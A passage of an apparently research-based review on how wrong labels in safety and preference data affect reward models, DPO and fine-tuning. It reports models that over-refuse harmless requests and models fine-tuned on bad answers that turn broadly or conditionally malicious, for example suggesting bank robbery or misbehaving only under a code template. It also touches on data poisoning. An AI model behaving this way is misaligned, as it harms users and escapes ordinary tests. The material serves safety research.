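*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides annotation error by source, which helps in choosing a remedy. If annotators contradict their own earlier labels, they may be tired or distracted and need shorter sessions. If each annotator is consistent but they disagree with each other, the guidelines may be unclear or some annotators may lack expertise. If an item is confusing enough, everyone may make the same mistake, so full agreement doesn't prove that a label is right.

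Two rounds of expert annotation are expensive, so *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the people with Llama and Qwen models. The models write reasons for every possible label and then score those reasons from 0 to 1. A label counts as an error if all its reasons score below a threshold. The models found reasons for nearly all three labels on every item, while people had supported an average of 1.76. The scoring is therefore essential, because a model's ability to justify a label is weak evidence that the label is right.

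Zuo and colleagues then removed the human labels that the models had flagged as errors and trained small classifiers on the rest. This improved the classifiers' F1 score in all 24 setups. But in 23 of them, it also moved the predicted mix of labels further from that of 100 crowd workers, which means the classifiers became worse at representing how much people disagree.

An audit of contrast pairs can record a third verdict, "disputed", when annotators still disagree after reading each other's reasons. If 100 accepted pairs include three that are clearly invalid and seven that are disputed, the audit should report 3% invalid and 7% disputed, because a single figure of 3% or 10% would hide how the disputed pairs were counted. A pair containing the question "How can I see where a phone has been this week?" may be disputed, and labelling the question "refuse" or "answer" would give a false impression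 of certainty.

### What a strict filter discards

A stricter filter leaves less noise. If it caught 95% of invalid pairs and rejected 30% of valid ones, the residual noise in the first example would fall from 3.8% to 1.2%, but the filter would reject 1,700 more valid pairs. A developer could easily replace them if they were a random selection, but a filter is most likely to reject valid pairs close to the boundary between two labels.

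Suppose 1,000 of the 8,500 valid pairs are hard cases, and the original filter rejects 5% of the easy pairs and 47.5% of the hard ones. It still rejects 10% of valid pairs overall, so f looks acceptable, but the developer has lost almost half of the hard pairs. A guard model learns the most about where the boundary lies from those hard pairs.

Error detectors tend to flag hard cases as mistakes. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4 rank labels by how likely they were to be wrong, 46 of the 100 most suspect labels were errors. At least 43 of the others were valid labels for items with more than one acceptable answer, so deleting all 100 would have removed about as many valid labels as errors. In *EVADE*, the share of valid labels that the models kept fell sharply once the threshold rose above about 0.7.

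Developers of safety data face the same trade-off. *SafeLens* (2026), a system for screening videos, filters out training examples that seem harmful to learning, but its developers concede that the filter may also remove correctly labelled ones. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) describes a test that removed preference pairs in which a judge model rated the preferred response as much less safe than the rejected one. The trained model became safer, but the trade-off between safety and helpfulness did not necessarily improve.

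To find out how many valid pairs a filter rejects, people need to read some of the rejected pairs as well as the accepted ones. In the first example, 850 of the 2,050 rejected pairs are valid, so a sample of 50 should contain about 20 valid pairs. If most of those 20 are hard cases, the developer can send borderline rejections to human reviewers and have the filter delete only the clear failures.

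## What wrong labels do to reward models and preference training

The invalid pairs that remain after filtering can mislead preference training in two ways. Some contain a wrong preference, marking the worse of two responses as better, so training pushes the model toward the worse response. Wrong preferences scattered at random mostly make a model less sure of the right answer, but if most of the labels for one kind of request are wrong, the model can learn the opposite preference for those requests. Other pairs contain a false equivalence, marking two texts as the same when they differ in something that matters. Training on these pushes the model to ignore the difference, which weakens a preference without reversing it.

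### From scores to preferences

Most preference training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. For responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2.94 gives 95%. The lead is also the log-odds of the preference, ln[p / (1 − p)]. To train a reward model, a developer minimizes the average of

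L(A, B) = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

over the data, where A is the response that the label marks as better.

DPO, one of the methods that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used on their revised answers, applies the same loss without a separate reward model. It defines the score of a response y as

r(y) = β log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives the response, π₀(y) is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it, and β is a constant. The score measures how much more likely training has made the response. Reward models and DPO use the same loss, so the same mathematics of wrong labels applies to both.

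*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that this loss pushes hardest on the pairs where the model disagrees most with the label. If a model gives A a 95% chance of being better, a wrong label favoring B pushes it 19 times as hard as a correct label favoring A (0.95 against 0.05). This helps the model correct its own mistakes, but it also amplifies the effect of wrong labels.

### Random flips and concentrated flips

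Suppose careful readers prefer A to B with probability p, and errors reverse each label with probability e, whatever the texts contain. A label favours A if the reader prefers A and no error occurs, or if the reader prefers B and an error reverses the label. The observed preference is therefore

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and e = 0.1, q is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86, and the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.82. A model with enough data and training will learn the probability of 0.86. Liang and colleagues prove that the same formula holds for DPO.

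Rearranging gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so random flips shrink every preference's distance from 50% by the same factor. The better response is still preferred more often as long as e is below one half.

The same number of errors can do more harm if they are concentrated in one part of the data. In the earlier example, 200 of the 300 remaining invalid pairs were dual-use. Suppose every invalid pair has a reversed preference and p is 0.95 throughout.

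| Pairs | Share reversed | Learned preference | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,950, errors spread at random | 3.8% | 0.92 | 2.39 |
| 500 dual-use pairs with 200 errors | 40% | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| The other 7,450 pairs with 100 errors | 1.3% | 0.94 | 2.72 |
| 500 dual-use pairs with all 300 errors | 60% | 0.41 | −0.36 |

In the last row, the model learns to prefer the worse response to dual-use requests, although 96% of the labels in the dataset are correct. This happens only if the model can distinguish dual-use requests from the rest. If it can't, the wrong labels weaken its preferences on all requests.

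If a generator is told to make a response worse and fails, the two responses may be equally good, so the pair is invalid even though its label doesn't reverse a real preference. If the label's direction is arbitrary, such a pair does half as much damage as a reversed label. But labels that come from how the pairs were built always favour the original response, so the model can instead learn an unintended feature that the rewriting introduced.

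### Experiments with random flips

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) describes an early experiment on a small T5 model trained with DPO to write summaries and continue dialogues. A larger model supplied the "true" preferences, and the researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. They measured how often the trained model's outputs beat those of the same model before preference training. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

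A dataset can tolerate more label noise when its good and bad examples differ more. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves this for a simplified model. If the two groups form tight, well-separated clusters in the model's embeddings, the error rate stays near zero until almost half the labels are wrong. If the clusters are loose, the amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels that are flipped. Compared with clean labels, training then needs at least about 1.6 times as much data when 10% of labels are flipped, six times as much at 30%, and 25 times as much at 40%.

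Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements, about willingness to make acausal trades and desire to remove safety precautions. The safety statements were less than a third as far apart in the embeddings, and accuracy on them fell sooner as the researchers flipped more labels. Contrast pairs may be vulnerable to wrong labels for the same reason, since a good counterfactual is meant to be close to its original.

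One result on safety is more encouraging. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models after replacing some of the labels with random ones, a milder change than reversing them because some random labels are right by chance. The safety score on RewardBench was 88.5% with a quarter of the labels replaced and 87.8% with half replaced, while the score on difficult chat questions fell from 67.8% to 63.6%. RewardBench's safety questions test whether a reward model favours refusal where it is appropriate. Refusing and complying are easy to tell apart, so the result is weak evidence about subtler pairs.

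In a more recent test for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They flipped some of the preference labels and compared the resulting models with the same model trained without added flips. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. The models trained on flipped labels had win rates of 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

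The comparison model's data was not clean either. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the UltraFeedback labels it checked. Some of those disagreements will be the reward model's mistakes, but the data probably contained many errors before the flips were added.

A developer may not notice the damage from wrong labels, because reward models are usually judged by how often they rank two responses correctly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations after randomly flipping some of the preference labels. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average margin by which the better response outscored the worse one shrank much faster, halving at 16.3% flipped labels for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for the larger Gemma-2-2B.

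The formula predicts this pattern, since random flips shrink the leads but keep their order. For a 95% preference, it puts the halving point at about 15%, close to DeBERTa's. Gemma's halving point was above 25%, the highest the formula allows. One possible reason is that Wu trained for a single pass over the data, which may be too short to reach the preference the formula describes.

As the real signal weakens, a reward model may rely more on superficial features. The correlation between response length and DeBERTa's score rose from 0.16 with no added flips to 0.29 with 30%. Wu also used the models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. When scored by a model trained without added flips, the responses picked by a model trained with 50% flips were no better than random picks. But the 50% model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who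 saw only those scores would have thought the responses were improving.

### When the errors are not random

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the pairs with the smallest leads almost destroyed the signal and changed DeBERTa's ranking on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the pairs with the largest leads changed it on 23%, and reversing the same share at random changed it on about 20%.

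This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that errors that were more common among closely matched responses were no worse than random ones. The formula suggests the results differ because Gao's simulated annotators were never more likely to be wrong than right about any pair, whereas Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. That doesn't explain why reversing the clearest pairs did so much less damage, since Wu reversed all of those too. Wu's result is still worrying for contrast pairs, because generators have the most trouble with borderline requests.

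UltraFeedback, whose scores and written critiques came from a model, once had a fault that was far from random. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the responses by score and found that some with the highest score, 10, had very negative critiques. It soon identified hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the problem to about 2,000. Wu reports a much larger effect, with the corrected ratings changing the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. The two figures count different things, since a corrected rating can change the winner even when the original score was not so obviously wrong.

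An error that gives top scores to bad responses reverses clear preferences rather than making close ones less certain. Argilla found such an error by looking at examples and comparing two fields that should have agreed. Developers of contrast pairs can do a similar check by having the generator explain each rewrite and comparing the explanation with the stored label.

### Preferences labelled by construction

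*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to produce preference pairs in which the model answers two versions of each prompt, for example one asking for a harmless response and one asking for a harmful response. The method marks the response to the "harmless" version as better without checking either text. The two versions differ in as few words as possible, to limit unintended differences between the responses.

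The usual alternative at the time was to generate two responses from the same prompt and have a model choose the better one. Those responses were often so similar that the choice was nearly arbitrary. RLCD's responses differ more, which makes the labels more accurate but provides fewer borderline examples.

Yang and colleagues tested the resulting preference models on 2,000 pairs that people had labelled. When LLaMA-7B generated the data, RLCD's model agreed with people on 64.4% of helpfulness pairs but only 52.4% of harmlessness pairs, barely better than guessing. The alternative's model did worse, agreeing on 60.6% of helpfulness pairs and 35.6% of harmlessness pairs. Yet people judged the assistant trained with RLCD considerably less harmful than the one trained with the alternative, so the low agreement may partly reflect errors in the human labels.

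To isolate the effect of the labels, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's response pairs but had the generating model relabel them, then trained on both versions. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred outputs from the model trained on the original labels on 86.0% of harmlessness prompts. With LLaMA-30B, that share fell to 54.6%, and for story outlines the relabelled data won 63.6% of comparisons. The original labels won clearly only when the model doing the relabelling was a poor judge. Today's judges are far stronger than LLaMA-30B, so this evidence no longer supports leaving RLCD's labels unchecked.

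The errors in constructed labels are also likely to cluster. A safety-trained generator may consistently refuse to write the harmful response on certain topics, which leaves pairs of two refusals with one arbitrarily marked as worse. Clustered errors are hard to correct with methods designed for random noise.

### Losses that correct for noise

One common correction trains on both orderings of each pair. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, apply this loss, called conservative DPO, to safety data:

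(1 − e) L(A, B) + e L(B, A)

With e = 0.1, the loss gives the given label a weight of 0.9 and its reverse a weight of 0.1, which trains the model towards 90% confidence in the label instead of certainty. This limits overconfidence but does not recover the original preference. If errors have already reduced a 95% preference to 86%, the loss trains the model towards 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.79, which is even further from the original 95%.

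Robust DPO subtracts the reversed ordering instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the loss as

[(1 − e) L(A, B) − e L(B, A)] / (1 − 2e)

This trains the model towards (q − e)/(1 − 2e) = (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.95, which is the original preference. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula again, with s = 1 − e and f = e.

Luo and colleagues compared both losses with *PLC-DPO* and their own method, which each estimate the reliability of individual labels. These two methods treat a label as suspect if the model being trained strongly favors the other response. The table shows win rates against DPO without added flips.

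| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO, given the true flip rate | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| *PLC-DPO* | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO did worse than no correction, as the calculation suggests. The last two methods also beat DPO without added flips (53.8% and 52.8%), so some of their advantage is unrelated to those flips.

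Conservative DPO may be more useful when e varies between pairs. Deng and colleagues set e for each pair using a small safety classifier that takes the model's activations as input. They presumably set it to one minus the classifier's confidence in the label, because their published formula uses the confidence itself, which would train the model towards the wrong response. On data built with the same classifier, Llama-2-7B gave slightly fewer unsafe responses with this loss (21.4%) than with ordinary DPO (22.8%).

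ROPO, the method by Liang and colleagues, needs no estimate of e for its loss. It works as follows:

1. Train with a loss that pushes less when the model strongly disagrees with a label, whereas DPO pushes more.
2. Remove the pairs with the highest loss, about 20% of the data.
3. Generate new responses to the removed prompts, and mark them as worse than the original responses.
4. Repeat.

When Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and reversed 40% of the labels, DPO's win rate fell from 90.6% to 82.7%, and ROPO's fell from 91.1% to 87.7%. ROPO's loss alone reached 86.3%, so it accounts for most of ROPO's lead over DPO. On a summarization dataset, ROPO led DPO by 16 percentage points even when no labels were reversed. Liang and colleagues attribute this to noise already in the data, but the new pairs that ROPO generates could also have helped.

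All these experiments reversed labels at random. Liang and colleagues call this the standard assumption, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real errors depend on the example and are more common for complex or ambiguous prompts. This objection is even stronger for machine-made pairs, because one generator can repeat a mistake thousands of times.

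In the dual-use example, if a developer gives robust DPO the overall error rate of 3.8%, the learned preference for the dual-use pairs rises only from 0.59 to 0.60, because their error rate is actually 40%. For the other pairs, it rises from 0.94 to 0.97, above the true value of 0.95.

ROPO's filter removes the correct labels when most of the labels in a group are wrong and the model can recognize the group. The model then learns the wrong preference for that group, which gives the correct labels the highest loss.

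Luo and colleagues simulated such errors by tying label flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the learned and true weights on all the features. DPO was off by 34 degrees on average, compared with 9 degrees when the labels were correct. Robust DPO was also off by 34 degrees, and the best method by 32. With random flips, DPO was off by 22 degrees, and again no method did much better. The corrections mostly fixed how strong the learned preferences were and did little to fix which features they relied on.

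They also derive a limit on how well any such method can detect reversed labels. Suppose the true preference p is known and a label has a 50% chance of being reversed. The best possible guess about whether it was reversed is wrong with probability 1 − p, which is 5% for a 95% preference but 40% for a 60% one. When the preference is close to even, a developer learns far more by reading the texts than by comparing the label with the model's predictions.

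*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its content. Developers of machine-made pairs can also use an audit to estimate a separate e for each group. With the correct rate of 40%, robust DPO would recover the 95% preference for dual-use pairs. But an estimate of 35% would give 80%, and 45% would give an impossible 140%. Relabeling the pairs or leaving them out is safer at such high error rates.

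### False equivalence

A developer can use paraphrases to make a reward model less sensitive to wording. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) do this in *reWordBench*, the study behind the robustness test on which Crome did well. Llama-3-70B paraphrases each response in the training data, and training minimizes

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))²

Here s is response y's score in the data, y′ is the paraphrase, and α sets the strength of the penalty for scoring y and y′ differently. They used α = 10.

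The table shows how often the reward models ranked two responses correctly, on the original texts and on average across all kinds of altered text. The paraphrase drop is how many percentage points this accuracy falls when a model paraphrases the texts.

| Category | Original texts, ordinary / with penalty | Altered texts, ordinary / with penalty | Paraphrase drop, ordinary / with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
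| Chat | 93.6% / 90.5% | 78.3% / 82.6% | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% / 66.4% | 54.1% / 57.7% | 6.6 / 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% / 78.9% | 75.3% / 73.1% | 11.8 / 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 84.9% | 65.9% / 69.1% | 4.9 / 5.5 |

The penalty made the reward model better on altered texts in every category except safety. In safety, the drop in accuracy from original to paraphrased texts shrank from 11.8 to 3.9 points, but mostly because accuracy on the original texts fell by 5.7 points. Accuracy on the paraphrased texts rose only from about 72.8% to 75.0%.

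Wu and colleagues suggest that safety suffered because their training data contained no explicit safety examples. That is plausible but incomplete, since the data contained no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, and reasoning still improved on altered texts. Invalid paraphrases could also have contributed. If Llama dropped a warning or softened a refusal, the penalty trained the reward model to ignore the change. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't strictly guarantee that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and that they made only small manual checks.

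The study does not test this explanation. A version without the penalty, which gave each paraphrase the original's score, also lost accuracy on the original safety texts (79.8%). The loss therefore doesn't depend on the penalty, but either invalid paraphrases or the lack of safety data could produce it. A developer could separate these two causes by training once on audited paraphrases and again after planting a known share of invalid ones.

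The penalty also has benefits. When reward models picked the best of 64 responses or selected training data, a judge model preferred the results from the reward model with the penalty in up to 59% of comparisons.

A toy model shows how false equivalences could erase a distinction. Suppose the correct difference in score between a response with a warning and one without it is d, and the reward model learns a difference D. The scored data pull D towards d. A share v of the paraphrase pairs wrongly treats the two responses as equivalent, which pulls D towards zero with penalty weight k. Training minimizes

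(D − d)² + kvD²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(D − d) + 2kvD = 0, so

D = d / (1 + kv)

With k = 10, the reward model keeps 91% of the difference if 1% of the pairs are invalid in this way, and 50% if 10% are. D never changes sign, so the model still scores the response with the warning higher, but by a smaller margin. False ties in Bradley–Terry training have a similar effect. A tie counts as half a win for each response, so wrongly marking 10% of pairs as ties has the same effect as reversing 5% of the labels.

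The toy model assumes that the reward model learns the value of the warning from every scored example. In real data, it might learn this from only a small share u of them, in which case D = d / (1 + kv/u). With k = 10, v = 1% and u = 5%, the reward model keeps only a third of the difference. The distinctions most at risk are therefore those that the scored data rarely cover and the paraphrasing model often gets wrong. In a general chat dataset, these could easily include safety warnings.

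## What wrong labels do to a model's safety behaviour

Invalid pairs can also reach a model directly when developers fine-tune it on prompts with example responses. The model can learn to comply with harmful requests if they are labelled "answer", or to over-refuse (refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones) if harmless requests are labelled "refuse". Small sets of closely matched examples can greatly change what a model refuses, so errors in them probably matter, but nobody has measured how many errors a model can tolerate.

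### From a wrong label to a wrong refusal

In pair D, the harmless question "How can I find my own lost phone?" has the label "refuse", so the pipeline attaches a response such as "I can't help with that." Fine-tuning on this pair makes the model more likely to refuse to help someone who has lost a phone.

The effect also spreads to other prompts. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the spread with an approximation:

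ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is the training prompt, y is the response attached to it, and x′ is any other prompt. K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts depend on its parameters. If K is large, a training step that makes the model refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models responded safely to over 90% of harmful prompts, but the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that look harmful. K between the harmful prompts and these harmless ones was high throughout training.

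Correct refusals can therefore cause over-refusal even without wrong labels. The wrong label in pair D would probably cause more, because a question about a lost phone is closer to other harmless questions, such as how to find a lost tablet. The opposite error, labelling "How can I track my partner's phone without them knowing?" as "answer", could make the model more willing to help with other kinds of secret surveillance.

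The damage from a wrong label depends on how the pipeline produces the response. López-Ávila and colleagues instruct the model to refuse each prompt in their harmful set, and keep the response if a guard model classifies it as a refusal. If the lost-phone question were in that set, its refusal would pass the check. The first attempt produced no accepted refusal for 19.88% of prompts, and retries with stronger instructions cut this to 0.20%. The researchers suggest that the failures may be the hardest examples. Some could also be harmless prompts that the generator put in the harmful set by mistake, in which case retrying would add wrongly labelled refusals to the data.

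A response can also be wrong when the label is right. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model responded to harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). It refused 17.5% of the time, so a developer who stored one unchecked response per prompt would label many refusals as answers. The researchers sampled four responses per prompt and found at least one usable answer for 91% of prompts. If refusals were independent, only about 0.1% of prompts (0.175⁴) would get four refusals, rather than 9%. The model must refuse some prompts consistently, and unchecked errors would be concentrated in those prompts.

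Reusing a label for a purpose it wasn't meant for creates similar errors. The preference dataset PKU-SafeRLHF marks the safer of two responses, which may still be unsafe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini classified the preferred response as unsafe in 82.2% of the pairs. A developer who fine-tuned on every preferred response would mostly train the model to comply with harmful requests.

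### Small matched sets have large effects

Safety training usually includes some harmless prompts with helpful answers, to limit over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* compares two sources of such prompts: Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions, and a set of 248 prompts that GPT-4o made by removing only the harmful content from the harmful training prompts. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help retrieving them legally.

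The researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that other developers had modified to refuse very few requests. The table shows averages of the published results over five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless training data | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Before safety training | 6.5% | 83.4% |
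| Llama 3 | About 22,000 general examples | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | 248 matched examples | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | Before safety training | 3.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | About 22,000 general examples | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 248 matched examples | 28.5% | 3.2% |

The matched examples prevented far more over-refusal with about a ninetieth of the data, but safety was slightly lower. The paper claims that these examples reduced refusals to below their level before training, but in these experiments refusals did not decrease on any harmless test set. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss a polite evasion.

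Replacing the 248 matched prompts with rewrites that could each drop one entity, event or action raised Llama 3's refusals on a set of everyday requests from 21.1% to 54.6%, almost as high as with the general examples (57.2%). A paraphrasing error that loses one detail could therefore remove much of the benefit of a matched prompt, even if the label stays correct.

Lu and colleagues also got a large effect from a small dataset. Before refusal training, they trained models to separate their representations of 500 harmful prompts from those of 250 harmless prompts that look harmful. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal, compared with 34% without this step. Its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts barely changed, from 95% to 94%. Adding the same 250 harmless prompts to the ordinary fine-tuning data raised the OR-Bench figure only to 53%.

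These results suggest that each wrong label does more harm in a matched set than in a general one, although neither study tested this by adding wrong labels. Ten wrong labels would make up 4% of the 248 matched examples but only 0.05% of the 22,000 general ones. The ten matched examples would also be very similar to harmful prompts, so by the approximation above they should strongly affect how the model treats those prompts. However, similar examples with correct labels might cancel out a few errors.

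The matched set probably contains some errors. The researchers asked GPT-4o to respond to each cleaned prompt and redid any that GPT-4o refused, but they concede that subtle harmful intent may remain. Training on a prompt with such intent would teach the model to comply with a harmful request.

### Does checking the data help?

López-Ávila and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They made two sets of harmless counterparts to harmful political prompts, one of 4,986 examples with unchecked responses and one of 5,000 examples whose responses a guard model had confirmed were not refusals. Both sets greatly reduced refusals of harmless prompts near the boundary, and the checked set gave no significant improvement over the unchecked one.

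The comparison is fairly well controlled, because the two sets share 4,961 prompts and the same model wrote the responses in both. But the researchers generated the second set from scratch instead of filtering the first, so the wording of the responses also differs.

The evidence does not show that checking is useless. The check tested only for refusals, so it could not detect a harmful prompt in the harmless set. It may also have had little to remove. When the researchers ran the same check on a different set of harmless prompts, only 63 of 12,018 responses failed. At that rate, the unchecked set would contain about 26 bad responses.

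The training method also limits the damage from a bad stored response. On harmless examples, the model learns to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself from before training. If the stored response is a refusal to which the frozen copy gives a low probability, the model learns to keep that probability low, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would teach it to produce the refusal.

In another of their comparisons, they replaced responses from an outside dataset with checked responses from the model itself, and refusals of the safe prompts in *XSTest* fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. The improvement can't be credited to the check alone, because the source of the responses changed too.

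In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), training on revised safety preference labels reduced refusals of benign prompts by 2.99 percentage points compared with training on the original labels (95% interval 1.82 to 4.15). The study doesn't establish that the revised labels were more accurate. With every set of labels tested, the trained models also refused fewer toxic prompts than the untrained model did.

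Adding more safety data can make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on maths problems. A few examples from the Aegis dataset made models much safer, but models became less safe as the share of BeaverTails examples grew. The paper suggests that low-quality or noisy examples may be the cause, which fits the estimates that 7% to 15% of BeaverTails labels are wrong. However, the two datasets differ in other ways, so testing this explanation would require training on a corrected version of BeaverTails.

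An older experiment shows that filtering can determine whether training works at all. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) concerns models that agree with users who are wrong. Each training prompt includes a claim, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and a user's opinion, which is randomly chosen to agree or disagree with the claim. The correct response depends only on the claim, so the model should learn to ignore the user's opinion.

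The researchers expected this to fail for claims the model couldn't judge, because the correct responses would look random. So they asked each model to judge 100,000 claims without showing it the user's opinion, and removed the ones it got wrong. After filtering, a 62-billion-parameter model rejected almost all false sums, even when the user endorsed them. Without filtering, its behaviour was erratic. An 8-billion-parameter model always agreed with the false sums, with or without filtering.

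This filter was designed to remove claims the model couldn't classify correctly. It would still remove some claims with wrong labels, because it would count the model's correct answers to them as mistakes. The test also used only false sums, so a model that always disagreed would have had a perfect score.

### Bad answers that spread beyond their topic

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one narrow area can make it give harmful answers in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

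*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because subtle errors are also harder to find.

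To test how much incorrect data causes misalignment, researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000. They asked the trained models 44 questions designed to bring out harmful behaviour. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only when 75% of the code was incorrect. The researchers warn that 25% is not a lower bound, because deliberate poisoning of training data can work with much smaller shares.

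They also examined the models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features. One feature is active mostly on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature makes an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it makes misaligned models behave better. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers on the test.

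The damage can be easy to reverse, at least on such tests. Training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code.

### Why two studies of the same model disagree

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) conclude in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* that safety drops dramatically when just 10% of the training data is wrong. Like Wang and colleagues, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, so neither the model nor the amount of data explains why the two results differ.

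Most of the disagreement arises because Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion conflicts with their own results. They scored answers to general questions from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful) and counted scores of 4 and 5 as "evil". With up to 50% bad data, the evil rate was zero in every area they report. For finance and law, it was between 0% and 9.5% with 75% bad data, and between 22.5% and 46.5% with 90%. For code, it stayed at zero throughout.

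With 10% bad data, the models also gave no dangerous answers about finance, health or law, but fewer of their answers were rated "excellent". In finance, 89 out of 100 answers got that rating before fine-tuning and 16 did after training with 10% obviously wrong answers. The number was 14 with 25% wrong answers and 17 with 50%, so the drop hardly depended on the amount of bad data. Fine-tuning itself may have caused it, for example by teaching a plainer style. The study doesn't rule this out because it didn't include a model fine-tuned on only correct answers.

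Without the 10% claim, the two studies disagree less, but misalignment still appeared at 25% bad data in one and 75% in the other. The 25% figure comes from health advice, and Ouyang and colleagues' health results can't be usefully compared with it because their health table on this measure repeats their finance figures exactly. Their test was probably also less sensitive, because they used a temperature of 0, at which a model gives its most likely answer, and this can miss harmful answers that appear only occasionally. The kind of error also matters. Subtly wrong finance advice produced a higher evil rate than obviously wrong advice at 90% bad data, but a lower one at 75%.

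### Harm that ordinary tests miss

A model can pass a general safety test and still behave badly on prompts that resemble its bad training examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

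They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they told the model to answer in a template that looks like code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code. Some misalignment appeared with as little as 5% insecure code.

This seems to conflict with the OpenAI study, in which models trained on 75% insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. A likely reason is that the OpenAI researchers mixed insecure code with secure code, so the format of a prompt gave no clue about whether the answer should be bad. When the good examples are all chat, a model can learn to behave badly only when code is involved.

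Further training may also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. It then gave misaligned answers to about 0.04% of standard questions and 0.41% of questions with the code template. Both rates are low, but the second is about ten times the first.

The table compares the mixtures by the lowest share of bad data at which the researchers report an effect.

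| Study | Training mixture | What the researchers measured | Lowest share with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
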